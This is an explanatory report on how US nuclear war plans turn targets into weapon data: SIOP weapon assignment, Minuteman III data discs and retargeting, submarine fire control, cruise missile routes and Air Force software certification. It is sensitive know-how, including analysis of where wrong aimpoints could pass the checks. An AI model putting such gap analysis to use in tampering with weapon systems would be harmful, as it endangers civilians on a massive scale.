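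Planning software must also work within limits such as a missile's range and flight time. In 1991 planners followed a rule they called "attack option purity", which required all the targets of a given missile or bomber to belong to the same option. SIOP-63 did not have this requirement.

Other limits are harder to express as numbers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Operations* (2019) notes that the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must involve their legal staff in planning and targeting, so they do not rely on software alone to make this comparison.

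Sometimes no assignment of weapons to targets satisfies every limit. A computer can show the conflict, but someone has to choose which limit to relax. For SIOP-63, the Joint Chiefs capped the fallout that the plan could deposit on friendly, neutral and satellite areas around the Soviet Union and China. Planners lowered yields, raised the height of explosions and changed delivery vehicles, but under some conditions the calculated doses still exceeded the caps, even without counting fallout from enemy weapons. The chiefs approved the plan anyway, asked the planners to keep looking for alternatives and had the Joint Staff re-examine the caps.

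Because the weapons for all targets come from the same force, changing one input can alter assignments elsewhere. Suppose that bunkers A and B each require a damage expectancy of 0.9 and have a lethal radius of 300 metres. Planners have assigned two weapons with a CEP of 200 metres to A, and two of the same yield but with a CEP of 100 metres to B. A revised hardness entry then cuts A's lethal radius to 200 metres, which lowers its damage expectancy to 0.70.

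The program can fix this by swapping the pairs. The more accurate weapons give 0.98 against A and the others give 0.92 against B, so both assignments meet the requirement without extra weapons. But different weapons will now strike B because of an entry about A. If that entry was wrong, a reviewer who examined only B would find a valid assignment and no trace of the error.

If planners had no weapons of higher accuracy to swap in, target A would need two more weapons from the reserve or from another target, which might then fall short of its own requirement. Option purity can spread the disruption further, because moving a missile into a different option means finding new targets there for all its warheads. STRATCOM's "stable nucleus" of carried-over assignments presumably limited such changes.

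### Timing the strikes

The calculated damage assumes that the weapons do not interfere with one another. GAO describes how planners resolved timing conflicts by adjusting launch times or changing the speed of incoming aircraft. McKinzie and colleagues explain that planners also check for conflicts between flight plans. Working out each missile's trajectory is a separate calculation.

Planners cannot move every strike freely, because some targets are time-sensitive. A bomber base, for instance, is worth much less as a target once the bombers have left. A swap like the one between bunkers A and B also changes flight times, so the computer must check the timing again.

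The danger of interference extends to allied weapons. According to GAO, the JSTPS reviewed NATO's separate nuclear plan to prevent overlaps. It did not review French plans, because France did not commit its nuclear forces to NATO.

### What policy, intelligence and software each determine

GAO's account shows how the United States divided responsibility for the calculation in 1991. Some of the organisations have since changed.

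| Part of the calculation | Who determined it |
|---|---|
| Attack options, damage criteria and limits on unintended damage | President, Secretary of Defense and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Location and hardness of targets | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Reliability and survival before launch | Commands responsible for the weapons |
| Weapon yields | Department of Energy laboratories |
| Effects of nuclear explosions | Defense Nuclear Agency |
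| Aimpoints, weapon assignments and timing | JSTPS, using its software |

A choice of method can still have the effect of policy. The SIOP-63 planners disagreed about when to count a weapon's chance of surviving until launch. The Navy, the Marine Corps and the Atlantic and Pacific commands wanted to include it only when assessing the finished plan. Including it when assigning weapons to targets lowers each weapon's damage expectancy, so a target may receive more weapons. Power included it at that stage because he understood that the Joint Chiefs wanted him to.

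Senior officials see little of this detail. General George Lee Butler, a former STRATCOM commander quoted by McKinzie and colleagues, recalled that military briefers reduced the plan to between 60 and 100 slides, which they presented in about an hour to the few officials cleared to see them.

The briefings that GAO describes included the plan's damage expectancy. Guidance set no minimum for an option as a whole, so officials had to judge whether the figure was good enough. GAO thought requirements for forces would probably rise if it fell too far. A higher estimate of a target's hardness could lower the figure. Estimates for some Soviet targets had changed several times, but only one change followed Soviet work to strengthen the targets. The others were Defense Intelligence Agency revisions based on weapons-effects tests, computer models or new intelligence. A higher estimate could therefore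 support a case for more or better weapons even if the Soviet Union had not strengthened them.

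## How does a planned target get into a missile, a submarine or an aircraft?

A finished war plan pairs each warhead with an aimpoint and a time, but a missile cannot steer by latitude and longitude alone. A computer must first convert the aimpoint into numbers specific to the launch position, missile and flight path. For land-based missiles, the Air Force does this in launch control centres near the silos. The Navy does it aboard the submarine, because the launch position keeps changing. Bombers and cruise missiles need a planned route as well as a target.

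### Preparing the Minuteman III data

The Minuteman III is the only US land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). About 400 are in silos across five states, and pairs of officers control them from buried launch control centres. Each centre has primary responsibility for ten missiles, and a squadron has five centres and 50 missiles.

STRATCOM sends its targeting for these missiles to the 625th Strategic Operations Squadron at Offutt Air Force Base, where STRATCOM is also based. The squadron keeps the missiles' targeting current and transmits it to the missile force, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's fact sheet *625th Strategic Operations Squadron* (November 2025). It also "develops and validates the targeting instructions", one of its officers says in *625 STOS supports Giant Pace 25-1* (Waller, 2025).

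The fullest public description of the process is Air Force Global Strike Command's instruction *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (April 2026). A squadron produces and validates four kinds of data disc, which travel to the missile bases under two-person control.

| Data disc | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Target and execution-plan inputs | Targets, timing and execution options for the missiles |
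| Targeting database | Launch-site positions, gravity values and weather data for calculating flights |
| Launch facility database | Position, gravity values and timer settings for each silo |
| Execution plan database | The attack option that each numbered launch command stands for |

The squadron uses a program called MERGER to build the launch facility database and another called QUICK to verify its data. Once a year, it builds and verifies the execution plan database for the whole force, using a separate program that works from a data set produced by the Mission Planning Program. Another program imitates the launch centre's computer so that the squadron can run the targeting calculations at Offutt. The Air Force requires nuclear safety certification for only some of these programs.

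The squadron is also the Air Force's verification agency for all ICBM targeting, so one unit both prepares the data and verifies them. For test launches, the instruction assigns the work to two officers from the squadron. A project officer generates and verifies the materials, and a verification officer monitors the work and takes part in a final quality check.

### From a target to a missile's constants

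A target reaches the launch control centre as a "target case", which specifies the missile, the target, details of the trajectory and settings for the warhead's fuze. The crew can load the case from stored data or type it at a keyboard. The database supplies default values for many entries to reduce typing.

The launch centre's computer then runs the Minuteman Operational Targeting Program, which simulates the missile's flight from its silo to the target and uses the results to generate constants for the missile's flight program. The launch centre encodes the constants and transmits them to the silo.

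Each set of constants fits only one combination of launcher and target. Two missiles in different silos need different constants for the same target, and a missile that receives a new target needs a new simulation. Anyone who wanted to compare a missile's constants with the aimpoint on STRATCOM's list would have to run the calculation again.

The Minuteman III's guidance computer stores four sets of target data, each of which defines a complete mission. The crew can replace one set without changing the others. When the missiles carried three warheads, a single set held the targets for all three. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* confirms that the missiles now carry only one warhead day to day.

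A second program in the launch centre, the Execution Plan Program, fits each missile into the larger attack by calculating constants for its execution options and launch timing. These take effect when the missile receives a preparatory launch command, which specifies the option to carry out. The command does not need to contain any coordinates because the missile already stores its targets and its instructions for each option.

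An error in the target data can move the point where a warhead lands, while an error in the execution plan data could assign a missile to the wrong option or launch time even if every aimpoint is correct. The missile might then fly through the effects of another weapon's explosion, which planners had timed the attack to avoid.

### Maps, gravity and weather

The Minuteman III uses inertial guidance. Instruments measure the missile's acceleration, and its computer adds up the measurements to work out its speed and then its position. According to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile*, an enemy cannot jam such a system because it needs no outside signal. But no outside signal can correct it either, so the missile needs very accurate information before it leaves the silo.

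The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency surveys the position of each launcher. All the positions use the World Geodetic System, the same mathematical model of the Earth's shape that GPS uses. The agency also supplies gravity values for each launch region, because a missile's accelerometers cannot sense gravity directly. An accelerometer in free fall reads zero even though gravity is accelerating it. The guidance calculation must therefore take gravity from a model, which needs regional values because differences in terrain and rock slightly alter gravity from place to place.

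Small errors at the start can matter because the rockets burn for only the first few minutes of a flight of about 35 minutes. By simple multiplication, a velocity error of 10 centimetres per second when the missile releases its warhead would put the warhead about 180 metres off course after half an hour of coasting, and the shape of the trajectory can increase the error further. The missile's usual published accuracy is about 200 metres.

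A real case from 1967 closely resembles the invented example of the analyst who swapped two digits. Northrop Grumman's company history, *ICBM*, recounts that Minuteman II reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads, kept falling short of their aimpoints in tests from Vandenberg in California. Advisers from the contractor TRW traced the misses mainly to a mistake in copying the notes of the site's gravity survey.

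Engineers found the mistake by comparing the planned impact point in the tests with the actual one. But the mistake was in the gravity data for Vandenberg, where the Air Force still launches its test missiles. A test flight from there would not reveal a similar copying error in the data for a silo in Montana.

Near the end of the flight, winds and air density change a reentry vehicle's path and affect how its fuze works. The targeting program uses annual averages, which the Combat Climatology Center compiles for many points over the target area, instead of a forecast for the day of the attack. Some error from the weather would therefore remain even if the program and its inputs were otherwise perfect.

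Another database contains the mass of every combination of missile and reentry system. The targeting database still holds coefficients for correcting the inertial instruments, although the targeting program no longer uses them.

### Delivery by disc and by message

At a missile base, only the target materials control officer or an alternate may open a package of discs. This officer compares the number on each label with a current list from Global Strike Command. The base must also confirm that its code-processing system can read a disc before using it in operations. If a disc fails, the base sets it aside and calls the squadron at Offutt.

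These checks can catch a damaged, outdated or incorrect disc, but they do not test whether a target's coordinates are right. Under the instruction, a base that discovers it has loaded the wrong disc or program into a silo must load the correct version as soon as possible and report the incident. It should also consider taking the missile off alert and preventing it from launching until the investigation is over.

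New targets can also arrive electronically. STRATCOM sends targeting in Force Direction Messages over the Air Force's strategic command network or by satellite. The message data can pass directly into the launch centre's control computer, which generates the constants and sends them to the missile. The crew then doesn't have to retype the target, which removes one source of copying errors but also one occasion when an officer would have had to read every number.

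While one launch centre transmits new data to a missile, a second centre continually cross-checks them, and any mismatch stops the transfer. The designers wanted to prevent unauthorised changes to the missile's data. Adkins describes this safeguard in *ICBM Command and Control*, drawing on his work on ICBM programs as an Air Force major.

Crews still carry some information to the silos by hand. The War Zone's *USAF Replaces Bulky Tape Cartridges For Loading Launch Codes Into ICBMs* (2017) describes the equipment that loads cryptographic data and other essential information into each missile. Until 2017, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota used tape cartridges that weighed about 45 pounds, held data for one missile and took 30 minutes to load. The replacement weighs 20 pounds, holds data for 12 missiles and loads each one in less than 10 minutes.

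### How retargeting became faster

The first Minuteman missiles, which entered service in 1962, were slow to retarget partly because each missile had to be turned to face the right way. Technicians took bearings from the North Star, used them to align a light beam inside the silo, and turned the missile to match. The target data came from Omaha, where SAC ran a targeting program on an IBM 709 mainframe. *Missile Guidance System*, a history of the Minuteman's computers, notes that the results went onto mylar or paper tape.

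A team then had to take the tape to the silo. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, the whole process took 16 to 24 hours for one missile and 45 days for the entire force. The article argues that this was acceptable while SAC expected to fire the missiles in one large strike at fixed targets, but too slow for a strategy with many options.

The later Minuteman II and III had a mirror inside the guidance platform that could rotate to the new direction, so the missile itself no longer had to be turned. In 1973 the Air Force began installing the Command Data Buffer, which calculated new target data near the missiles and sent them to the silos by buried cable. With this system, retargeting a missile took about 25 minutes.

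Each squadron could process only one missile at a time, but all the squadrons could work at once. A squadron's fifty missiles, at 25 minutes each, would take just under 21 hours, which fits the Air Force's estimate of 20.5 hours for the entire Minuteman III force. The Minuteman II force got remote retargeting later. In 1980, GAO described it as part of a Senate committee's proposal, which SAC officials did not expect Congress to approve.

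By the mid-1980s SAC wanted an even faster system, partly because the Soviet Union was fielding more mobile missiles. This led to a new console, REACT (Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting), which reached the Minuteman III bases by the summer of 1996. It combined message handling, missile control and retargeting at one desk for two officers. Adkins notes that REACT automated the work of the older consoles but did not upgrade the 1960s cable network, which carried only 1.3 kilobits per second.

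| Method | Time for one missile | Time for the whole force |
|---|---|---|
| Tape carried to the silo | 16 to 24 hours | 45 days |
| Command Data Buffer, from 1973 | About 25 minutes | About 20.5 hours |
| REACT, by 1996 | A few minutes | Less than 10 hours |

The REACT figures come from two sources. *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System* gives the time for the whole force, which works out to less than 12 minutes per missile if each squadron still handled one at a time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* gives "a few minutes" for tasks that took 30 or 40 minutes under the old system. The two times may cover slightly different tasks, but they show a change of similar scale.

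All these times are for new targets. Switching to targets already stored in the missile's memory takes only seconds. Retargeting also happened outside crises. Nuclear Companion reports that one wing had to retarget up to 22 missiles a month because of guidance system maintenance. When a missile came off alert, another had to cover its targets.

REACT made retargeting faster, so an error in a new set of targets could reach every missile overnight, before anyone noticed it. With tapes, the error would have reached only a small part of the force in the first few days. REACT also let the Air Force correct an error just as quickly as it spread.

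### The 1994 detargeting pledge

In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. The *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) set a deadline of 30 May. On 31 May, Pentagon spokeswoman Kathleen DeLaski announced that the United States had finished.

The United States detargeted its missiles by changing their data. According to *Defense Department Report, Tuesday, May 31* (1994), a summary of DeLaski's briefing, the 500 Minuteman III missiles were now aimed at the oceans. The newer Trident and Peacekeeper missiles held no targeting information. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the Minuteman's older computer needed a constant alignment reference, so it had to have some target. Britain also detargeted its missiles, by its own decision.

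DeLaski called the step an important symbol but acknowledged that neither country could actively verify the other's compliance and that the United States could retarget its missiles "fairly quickly". The Federation of American Scientists said retargeting would take seconds to minutes. A time of seconds would make sense if the missiles kept wartime targets in some of their other target sets, though the announcement did not address this.

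The Department of Defense reaffirmed the practice in its 2022 review, listing open-ocean targeting among its confidence-building measures. The United States made the pledge without changing any warhead, rocket or silo, and could reverse it the same way.

### Submarines and the role of Dahlgren

A submarine cannot use constants calculated in advance for a single launch point, because planners do not know where it will be when an order comes. The Navy gave this problem to its laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, now part of the Naval Surface Warfare Center. Dahlgren has worked ever since on the software that targets, prepares and launches submarine missiles.

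Gates's *Early Dahlgren Roles in the Submarine Launched Ballistic Missile System Development* describes the first solution. Ideally, a computer aboard the submarine would have calculated the guidance data just before launch, using the vessel's current position, but digital computers in the late 1950s were too large for a submarine and too unreliable to depend on for a launch. Dahlgren therefore simulated trajectories on the Naval Ordnance Research Calculator, then the most powerful scientific computer in operation. Mathematicians there used the simulations to derive functions that gave the guidance data for different launch and target points.

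Dahlgren printed the results on target cards. When USS *George Washington* left on the first nuclear deterrent patrol in November 1960, it carried about 300,000 of them, or nearly 19,000 for each of its 16 Polaris missiles. It needed so many because the guidance data depended on the submarine's position as well as the target.

The next missile, Poseidon, carried several warheads for separate targets. The Polaris method was no longer accurate enough and would have given the submarine's computers too much to calculate before launch. In 1964 and 1965, Dahlgren developed a method that divided the calculation between the submarine and the missile. In flight, the missile would work out its own position and steer using a simplified model that treated the Earth as a perfect sphere. Before launch, the submarine's fire control system, the computers that prepare and fire the missiles, would calculate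 how far this simplification would throw off each warhead and shift the target point by a matching amount in the opposite direction.

A Poseidon missile therefore aimed at a point slightly away from its real target, and the errors in its simplified model brought the warhead onto the target. The offset had to match the missile's steering program, or the warhead would miss. Gates writes that Trident I and Trident II used the same principle, with better data and more computing power aboard the submarine.

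As submarine missiles became more complex, the number of people working on them at Dahlgren grew from about 100 in the early 1970s to more than 300 by 1980. Dean, an engineer, recalls in the memoir *My Years in the SLBM Program* that the staff were developing new quality checks in the late 1970s to bring the fire control software close to zero defects. In the early 1980s, Dahlgren split the work between two divisions, one for missile analysis and accuracy and the other for software, quality assurance and delivery to the fleet. The software for Trident I went to the submarines on removable magnetic disks, and the software for Trident II on high-density tape.

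Dean also recalls a failure that shows how much a simulation depends on what its programmers include. In March 1989, a Trident II missile rose from the water on its first submarine test, spun out of control and self-destructed. Gates, who then led the missile assessment group, guessed that the nozzles had jammed to one side. When he added this fault to Dahlgren's missile model, the model reproduced the spin. Investigators later found that the plume of water behind the missile had risen higher than expected and entered the nozzle.

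Joyce (2016), in *Admiral Honors Navy Scientist for Leadership Impacting U.S. Fleet Ballistic Missile Program*, reports that Dahlgren now develops and maintains both the mission planning software and the weapons control software, and tests targeting data. A division of 125 scientists and engineers checks the quality of Dahlgren's submarine missile products before they go to the US and British fleets and to STRATCOM. Britain puts its own warheads on the Trident II missiles it gets from the United States.

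Having one laboratory do all this makes it easier to keep the planners' model of the missile consistent with the submarine's. But if both models contain the same mistaken assumption, comparing them will not reveal it. A fault that Dahlgren's reviewers missed in a shared product could also reach both countries' submarines.

The Navy took longer than the Air Force to modernise retargeting. According to Nuclear Companion, planning for the SLBM Retargeting System, the Navy's counterpart to REACT, dates to July 1985. The Navy began deploying the system in October 2003.

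### Bombers and cruise missiles

An aircraft needs a route, fuel stops and a schedule as well as an aimpoint, so the SIOP-63 planners put each sortie's route and times on a separate card. The data the weapon itself needs depend on its type. An unguided bomb needs no target data, because the aircraft's computer calculates where to release it using the wind and the aircraft's position, height and speed. The newer B61-12 bomb has a tail kit that can steer it, so in guided mode the aircraft must give the bomb a target position before release.

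A cruise missile needs the most preparation. The AGM-86B, which B-52 bombers carry, can fly for more than two hours after release, long enough for small errors in its inertial navigation to build up. At planned points along the route, the missile measures the height of the ground below, compares the profile with a stored elevation map, and corrects its estimate of its position. Planners must therefore prepare the route and the maps as well as the target. They must also choose ground with a distinctive shape for these points, since flat land and open water have much the same profile everywhere.

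Terrain matching can correct an error in the missile's position but not one in the target's position. One B-52 can carry up to 20 of these missiles, and each missile needs its own mission data.

### People and programs between plan and weapon

The three routes differ most in where the last calculation takes place and who is there when it does.

| | Minuteman III | Trident submarine | Bomber with bombs |
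|---|---|---|---|
| Launch or release position | Fixed and surveyed in advance | Known only near launch | Known only near release |
| Last targeting calculation | Launch control centre | Submarine's fire control system | Aircraft's computer |
| People present | Launch crew | Submarine crew | Aircrew |

The Minuteman route has the most detailed public description. The 2026 instruction names ten programs between STRATCOM's targeting and the warhead's release. Five at Offutt prepare, check or simulate the data, three in the launch centre calculate the constants and manage their transfer, and two in the missile's computer control the missile in the silo and in flight. The people involved include the targeting squadron, the disc couriers, the base's target materials and codes staff, and the launch crews.

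Most of these people could notice that something has changed on the way, such as a wrong disc or a mismatch between two launch centres. Few have any reason to know what stands at the target's coordinates. The flight simulation can show that a missile cannot reach a target, but a missile that can reach the intended bunker can usually also reach a town 13 kilometres from it. The published Minuteman procedures include no step after the data leave Offutt in which someone compares the aimpoint with the original intelligence.

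A submarine crew is in much the same position, since the fire control system calculates how to reach whatever target it receives. A bomber crew may have a better chance of noticing a mistake if they have studied the target area and can see it on their sensors as they approach. They lose most of that advantage when they release a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away from the target.

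## Which targeting programs must be certified, and which are exempt?

The Air Force requires nuclear safety certification for the programs that turn a target into a missile's constants, and for two programs at Offutt that verify databases before crews use them. It exempts two other programs at Offutt that produce data, and the software that plans aircraft missions.

The certification rules come from two documents. Manual 91-119, the Department of the Air Force's design criteria for nuclear weapon software, applies to every Air Force nuclear weapon system. Air Force Global Strike Command's April 2026 instruction covers how the command certifies and controls software for the Minuteman III.

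### Why targeting counts as a critical function

The U.S. Air Force has long listed targeting among the critical functions that weapon designers must control, although the Department of Defense's four surety standards leave out the choice of target. The Air Force's *Design, Evaluation, Troubleshooting, and Maintenance Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) names six of these functions: authorization, prearming, launching, releasing, arming and targeting.

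The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, a military standard, counts targeting as critical for missiles with self-contained guidance and links it to the "protection of friendly territory". Unlike a bomber, an inertially guided missile cannot be turned back after launch, so the concern is presumably that a guidance fault could bring an armed warhead down on an ally or the United States.

The only numerical limit under targeting in the 1994 instruction fits this reading. It is 1 in 1,000 per missile for the "erroneous issuance of good guidance signal" by a ground-launched missile, meaning a false indication that the guidance has worked. A missile flying accurately toward a wrongly chosen point would produce a correct signal, so the limit never applied to planning errors.

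The limit is also much looser than those for accidental ignition or launch. The same table allows a probability of 1 in 10 million per missile for accidental ignition of the rocket motor, and 1 in a trillion for an inadvertent programmed launch, both over the system's lifetime. The difference makes sense if the Air Force assumed that a false guidance signal would matter only after someone had deliberately launched the missile.

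Manual 91-118, the companion to the software manual, covers the design of weapon systems as a whole. The Department of the Air Force (2023) version renames the targeting function in the list "Navigation Validation" and keeps the limit of 1 in 1,000 per missile. Before a guided missile ends its guided flight or detonates, the system must confirm that the weapon is on course for an "authorized target". If it cannot, the weapon must not produce a nuclear explosion. A guided bomb must receive this confirmation between leaving the aircraft and arming, and must not receive it if the bomb cannot be guided to detonate within specified boundaries around the target.

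The change seems to be mainly in name. Designers must still show, within a calculated probability, that "erroneous targeting" will not occur during the system's lifetime. The newer term describes the requirement more exactly, since the weapon's guidance computer can compare its course only with the location someone has loaded. "Authorized target" could in principle mean more than the loaded location, because nobody authorized an attack on the town in the earlier example of the mistyped longitude.

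### Targeting data as a Critical Signal

The basic rule in Manual 91-119 covers nuclear weapon system software that receives, stores, processes or transmits data to "Target", prearm, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon. "Software" here includes configuration files and data files that affect how the weapon system operates, and logic built into computer chips. Taken alone, the rule could cover much planning software.

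The manual then narrows the rule with the concept of a Critical Signal, which is an action or transfer of information that deliberately helps to activate a critical function, or to disable one and make the weapon safe. The signal begins with human intent, meaning the action of an authorized person, and ends with an effect on the weapon system. For example, when a crew member commands the release of a bomb, the signal runs from that action through the aircraft's computers to the release mechanism. The office responsible for the weapon system must trace every signal path, identify each component along it and show how the design protects the signal.

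Target coordinates are unusual in this group because they do not ready a weapon for use. The manual includes them under Navigation Validation, which requires the weapon system to validate the target's location before it enables the weapon's fuze and to protect the targeting data "as a Critical Signal". If a software failure has compromised the location of the target or of the weapon, the software must invalidate the navigation information and prevent arming. A coordinate corrupted inside the weapon system is therefore a safety problem under Air Force rules, even if nobody has armed or launched anything without authority.

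A component can handle a Critical Signal without affecting it. The manual uses the word "impact" for the cases that matter, and recognises only two:

1. The component's design allows it to interpret what the signal means.
2. The component can alter the signal in a way that would wrongly activate a critical function or stop the system from returning to a safe state. This case does not apply if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and valid.

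The manual gives the example of a device that converts a prearm signal from one digital format to another. If encryption protects the signal and the device cannot interpret it, the device cannot meaningfully change it and so has no safety impact. By the same test, a radio link that carries encrypted target coordinates would have no safety impact, but a program that reads the coordinates and calculates a trajectory from them would.

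### The exemption for aircraft planning software

A note in the same passage exempts aircraft mission planning software from nuclear safety design certification because "the operator establishes human intent by entering targeting data into the nuclear weapon system".

The argument depends on where a Critical Signal starts. If it starts when an authorized person enters the target, a planning computer's earlier work was done before there was a signal to protect. In that case, the software is not on the path that the manual requires the program office to trace, even though it may have worked out the route and supplied the coordinates.

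The manual therefore treats the same coordinates as ordinary data on a planning workstation but protects them as a Critical Signal once they are in the aircraft. It also requires the system to detect improper entries and notify the operator. On aircraft with more than one crew member, it allows only one of them at a time to enter targeting data.

The manual does not define "entering", so it is less clear what the word includes. The exemption's wording covers both typing a coordinate and loading a prepared file, but it fits typing better, because an operator has to read every digit to type it and may read none when loading a file. Whether the exemption is justified depends on how much checking the operator can do.

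The note applies only to aircraft, and the manual has no matching exemption for missile planning software. This may be partly because missile crews do not always enter targets themselves, since stored data or a message from STRATCOM can supply them.

### Three levels of checking

The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch chooses among three kinds of examination for software that needs certification. Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) is the strictest, followed by Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE). The lightest is Nuclear Safety Regression Testing, which repeats selected tests after a change to software that the Air Force has already certified.

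| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Software that starts, validates or affects a Critical Signal | Software that carries targeting data within the delivery platform | Updates unlikely to affect nuclear functions |
| Who does it | Independent organisation | Independent organisation | Developer, or an organisation the program office names |
| Source of the tests | Checkers write their own tests for sabotage and unintended actions | Checkers may use the developer's tests | Developer's existing tests |
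| Search for sabotage | Yes | No | No |

Targeting software that only carries data within the "delivery platform", such as an aircraft, should go through NSATE. Software that affects or validates the data should go through NSCCA, because targeting data have the status of a Critical Signal. So should any software that shares unprotected memory with it, since a fault in one program could corrupt the other. The reference to the delivery platform is further evidence that the manual's rules were meant for targeting data inside the weapon system, not at planning headquarters.

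NSATE checks whether software meets its safety requirements. NSCCA must also establish that the software does nothing else that could violate nuclear safety. Its checkers look for features that someone may have added deliberately, and they protect their own work against sabotage. In both processes, the checkers finish by rebuilding the program from its source code and confirming that the result matches the developer's delivered version bit for bit. Otherwise, they might approve one version while the Air Force installed another.

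The independence rules are the same for both:

- The developer and the checkers may not belong to the same company. If both are government organisations, they may not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency.
- A developer may not hire a former checker for the same software program until at least three years have passed, or one full release cycle if that is longer.
- The checkers sign nondisclosure agreements and may not share their test plans or methods with the developer. Even their reports of faults should not reveal which test found the problem.
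- The checkers obtain their tools from the original suppliers wherever possible, and accept from the developer only what they need to reproduce its working environment.

These rules make it hard for a developer to write software that merely passes the test. If the checkers find signs of intentional sabotage, they must report them directly to the Safety Center.

The separation is incomplete because the program office responsible for the software also chooses the checkers, subject to the Safety Center's approval. Under the manual, the checkers send their final report directly to the Safety Center, but under the missile instruction, an independent contractor gives its NSCCA report to the missile program office, which approves it and includes it in a package for the Safety Center. The contractor may well also send the report directly to the Safety Center, but the instruction describes only the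 route through the program office.

Software certified by the Safety Center still needs approval from Global Strike Command's operations directorate, which reviews the safety findings and the results of operational testing to decide whether the software is ready for use. The directorate can field certified software with a known fault only if two safety offices approve and the fault does not affect nuclear surety. If software fails certification, any plan to correct it must allow for the time and cost of another NSCCA.

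### Which Minuteman programs are certified

The missile instruction requires nuclear certification for software that "commands, controls, targets, or retargets ICBMs" and for associated support software. It sorts the programs and discs used in targeting into "critical" and "non-critical" components, and states the certification status of four programs at Offutt.

| Program or disc | Job | Nuclear certification | Component list |
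|---|---|---|---|
| MERGER | Produces the launch facility database | Not certified | Non-critical |
| QUICK | Verifies the data in that database | Certified | Critical |
| Mission Planning Program | Produces a data set for the execution plan database | Not certified | Non-critical |
| Execution Plan Program (EPP) Database Generator | Builds the execution plan database from that data set and verifies its data | Certified | Critical |
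| Launch centre programs | Calculate missile constants and manage their transfer | Required by the general rule | Critical |
| Programs in the missile's computer | Control the missile in the silo and in flight | Required by the general rule | Critical |
| Data discs | Carry targets, execution options and databases | No status given | Non-critical |
| Strategic Targeting Support Software | Simulates the launch centre's computer at Offutt | No status given | On neither list |

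The Mission Planning Program runs on the targeting squadron's computer and is separate from STRATCOM's similarly named Mission Planning and Analysis System, the part of ISPAN that plans for US nuclear forces. The program's output goes into the annual database that matches numbered launch commands with attack options. Under the instruction, it has no role in choosing targets or assigning weapons, so we can't infer from its lack of certification how STRATCOM treats its own planning system.

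MERGER and QUICK are the clearest example of a certified program checking the output of an uncertified one. The instruction does not explain why only QUICK needs certification. The most likely reason is that a mistake by MERGER should not reach a missile unless QUICK misses it. This would fit the principle in manual 91-119 that a component has no impact on a Critical Signal if the receiver can verify the signal.

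A hypothetical example shows why the arrangement is attractive. If MERGER put an error into one database in a hundred, and QUICK missed one in a hundred of those errors, only one database in 10,000 would pass with an error. The Air Force could then concentrate its most expensive examination on the checker. But the calculation assumes the two programs fail independently. If both relied on the same wrong information, QUICK could miss far more than one error in a hundred. The instruction does not describe what QUICK compares the data with, so outsiders cannot tell how far the assumption holds.

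Building and checking are less clearly separated in the second pair. The EPP Database Generator builds the execution plan database from the Mission Planning Program's data set and also verifies the data. If it misread part of that data set, the same fault could cause it to write a wrong entry and then accept that entry as correct. Certification is meant to find such faults, but there is no separate checker equivalent to QUICK. Air Force Global Strike Command's 2019 version of the instruction applied the same certification requirements and exemptions to the four programs, but did not mention that the generator verifies data. The 2026 version added that statement without explaining whether the program had changed.

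All four programs run on one computer system at Offutt, and the instruction also lists that system's hard drives as critical components. Manual 91-119 calls for NSCCA on software that shares unprotected memory with nuclear critical software, so it is unclear from either document why the two checking programs are uncertified. The squadron may keep the programs separate in memory, or the Safety Center may not regard the checking programs as nuclear critical in the manual's sense.

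The missile program office must still test and release uncertified programs, and Global Strike Command's operations directorate must approve them for use. The instruction calls the process "nearly identical" to the one for certified software, except that it omits NSCCA and nuclear certification. These are large exceptions, because they remove the independent search for sabotage and the Safety Center's decision. The rule for known faults is also more relaxed. The operations directorate and the program office can agree to field an uncertified program with a minor fault, and the instruction does not require the safety offices to approve.

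### Target discs: non-critical but under two-person control

The disc that carries targets and execution options to the missile bases can determine where a warhead lands, but it is on the non-critical list, along with the three database discs. The Air Force keeps it under two-person control to protect "system integrity", and does the same for MERGER and the Mission Planning Program. The main exceptions are test versions that contractors, the program office and the test squadron use.

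Two-person control can stop someone from swapping or altering a disc, and certification examines whether a program's design is sound, but neither checks whether the target on the disc is the right one.

It is unclear whether a certified program also checks the disc of target inputs. The instruction pairs QUICK with the launch facility database and the EPP Database Generator with the execution plan database, but it names no certified program at Offutt that verifies the disc. The squadron must "produce and validate" the disc, and it can run the launch centre's targeting calculations on its simulator. After the disc reaches a base, the certified targeting program in the launch centre processes the target, but it only calculates how to reach the location.

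This is in some tension with manual 91-119, whose definition of software includes data files that affect a weapon system's operation. A file of targets would seem to qualify. Global Strike Command does treat one database as critical, the one that holds the mass of each missile and warhead configuration and the model of the Earth's shape. A practical explanation, which the instruction does not give, is that those values seldom change, whereas planners revise targets routinely, and an NSCCA for each new set would be unworkable.

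The manual also has rules for discs that carry "Critical Data", another term it does not define. If a disc can be written only once, the developer must start with a new one, record everything in a single session, and close the recording so that nobody can add to it. The developer must then compare the copy with the original bit by bit, using software other than the program that wrote the disc. If these rules apply to the target discs, they protect well against copying errors and tampering, but not against a wrong coordinate in the original.

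### Taking the planned target as given

The missile instruction lists five dangers that NSCCA is meant to rule out: unauthorized or inadvertent arming and launch, premature or unsafe operation, misleading displays, mishandling of secret codes, and delivery of a nuclear weapon "outside the specified boundary of the planned target".

This is the most direct statement in either document about where a weapon lands, and it measures the error from the planned target. If the boundary were a circle 1 kilometre across, centred on the planned aimpoint, a fault in the targeting program that sent the warhead 13 kilometres away would be the kind NSCCA is supposed to find. But if the planned aimpoint itself were 13 kilometres from the bunker, a warhead that landed on the aimpoint would still be inside the boundary.

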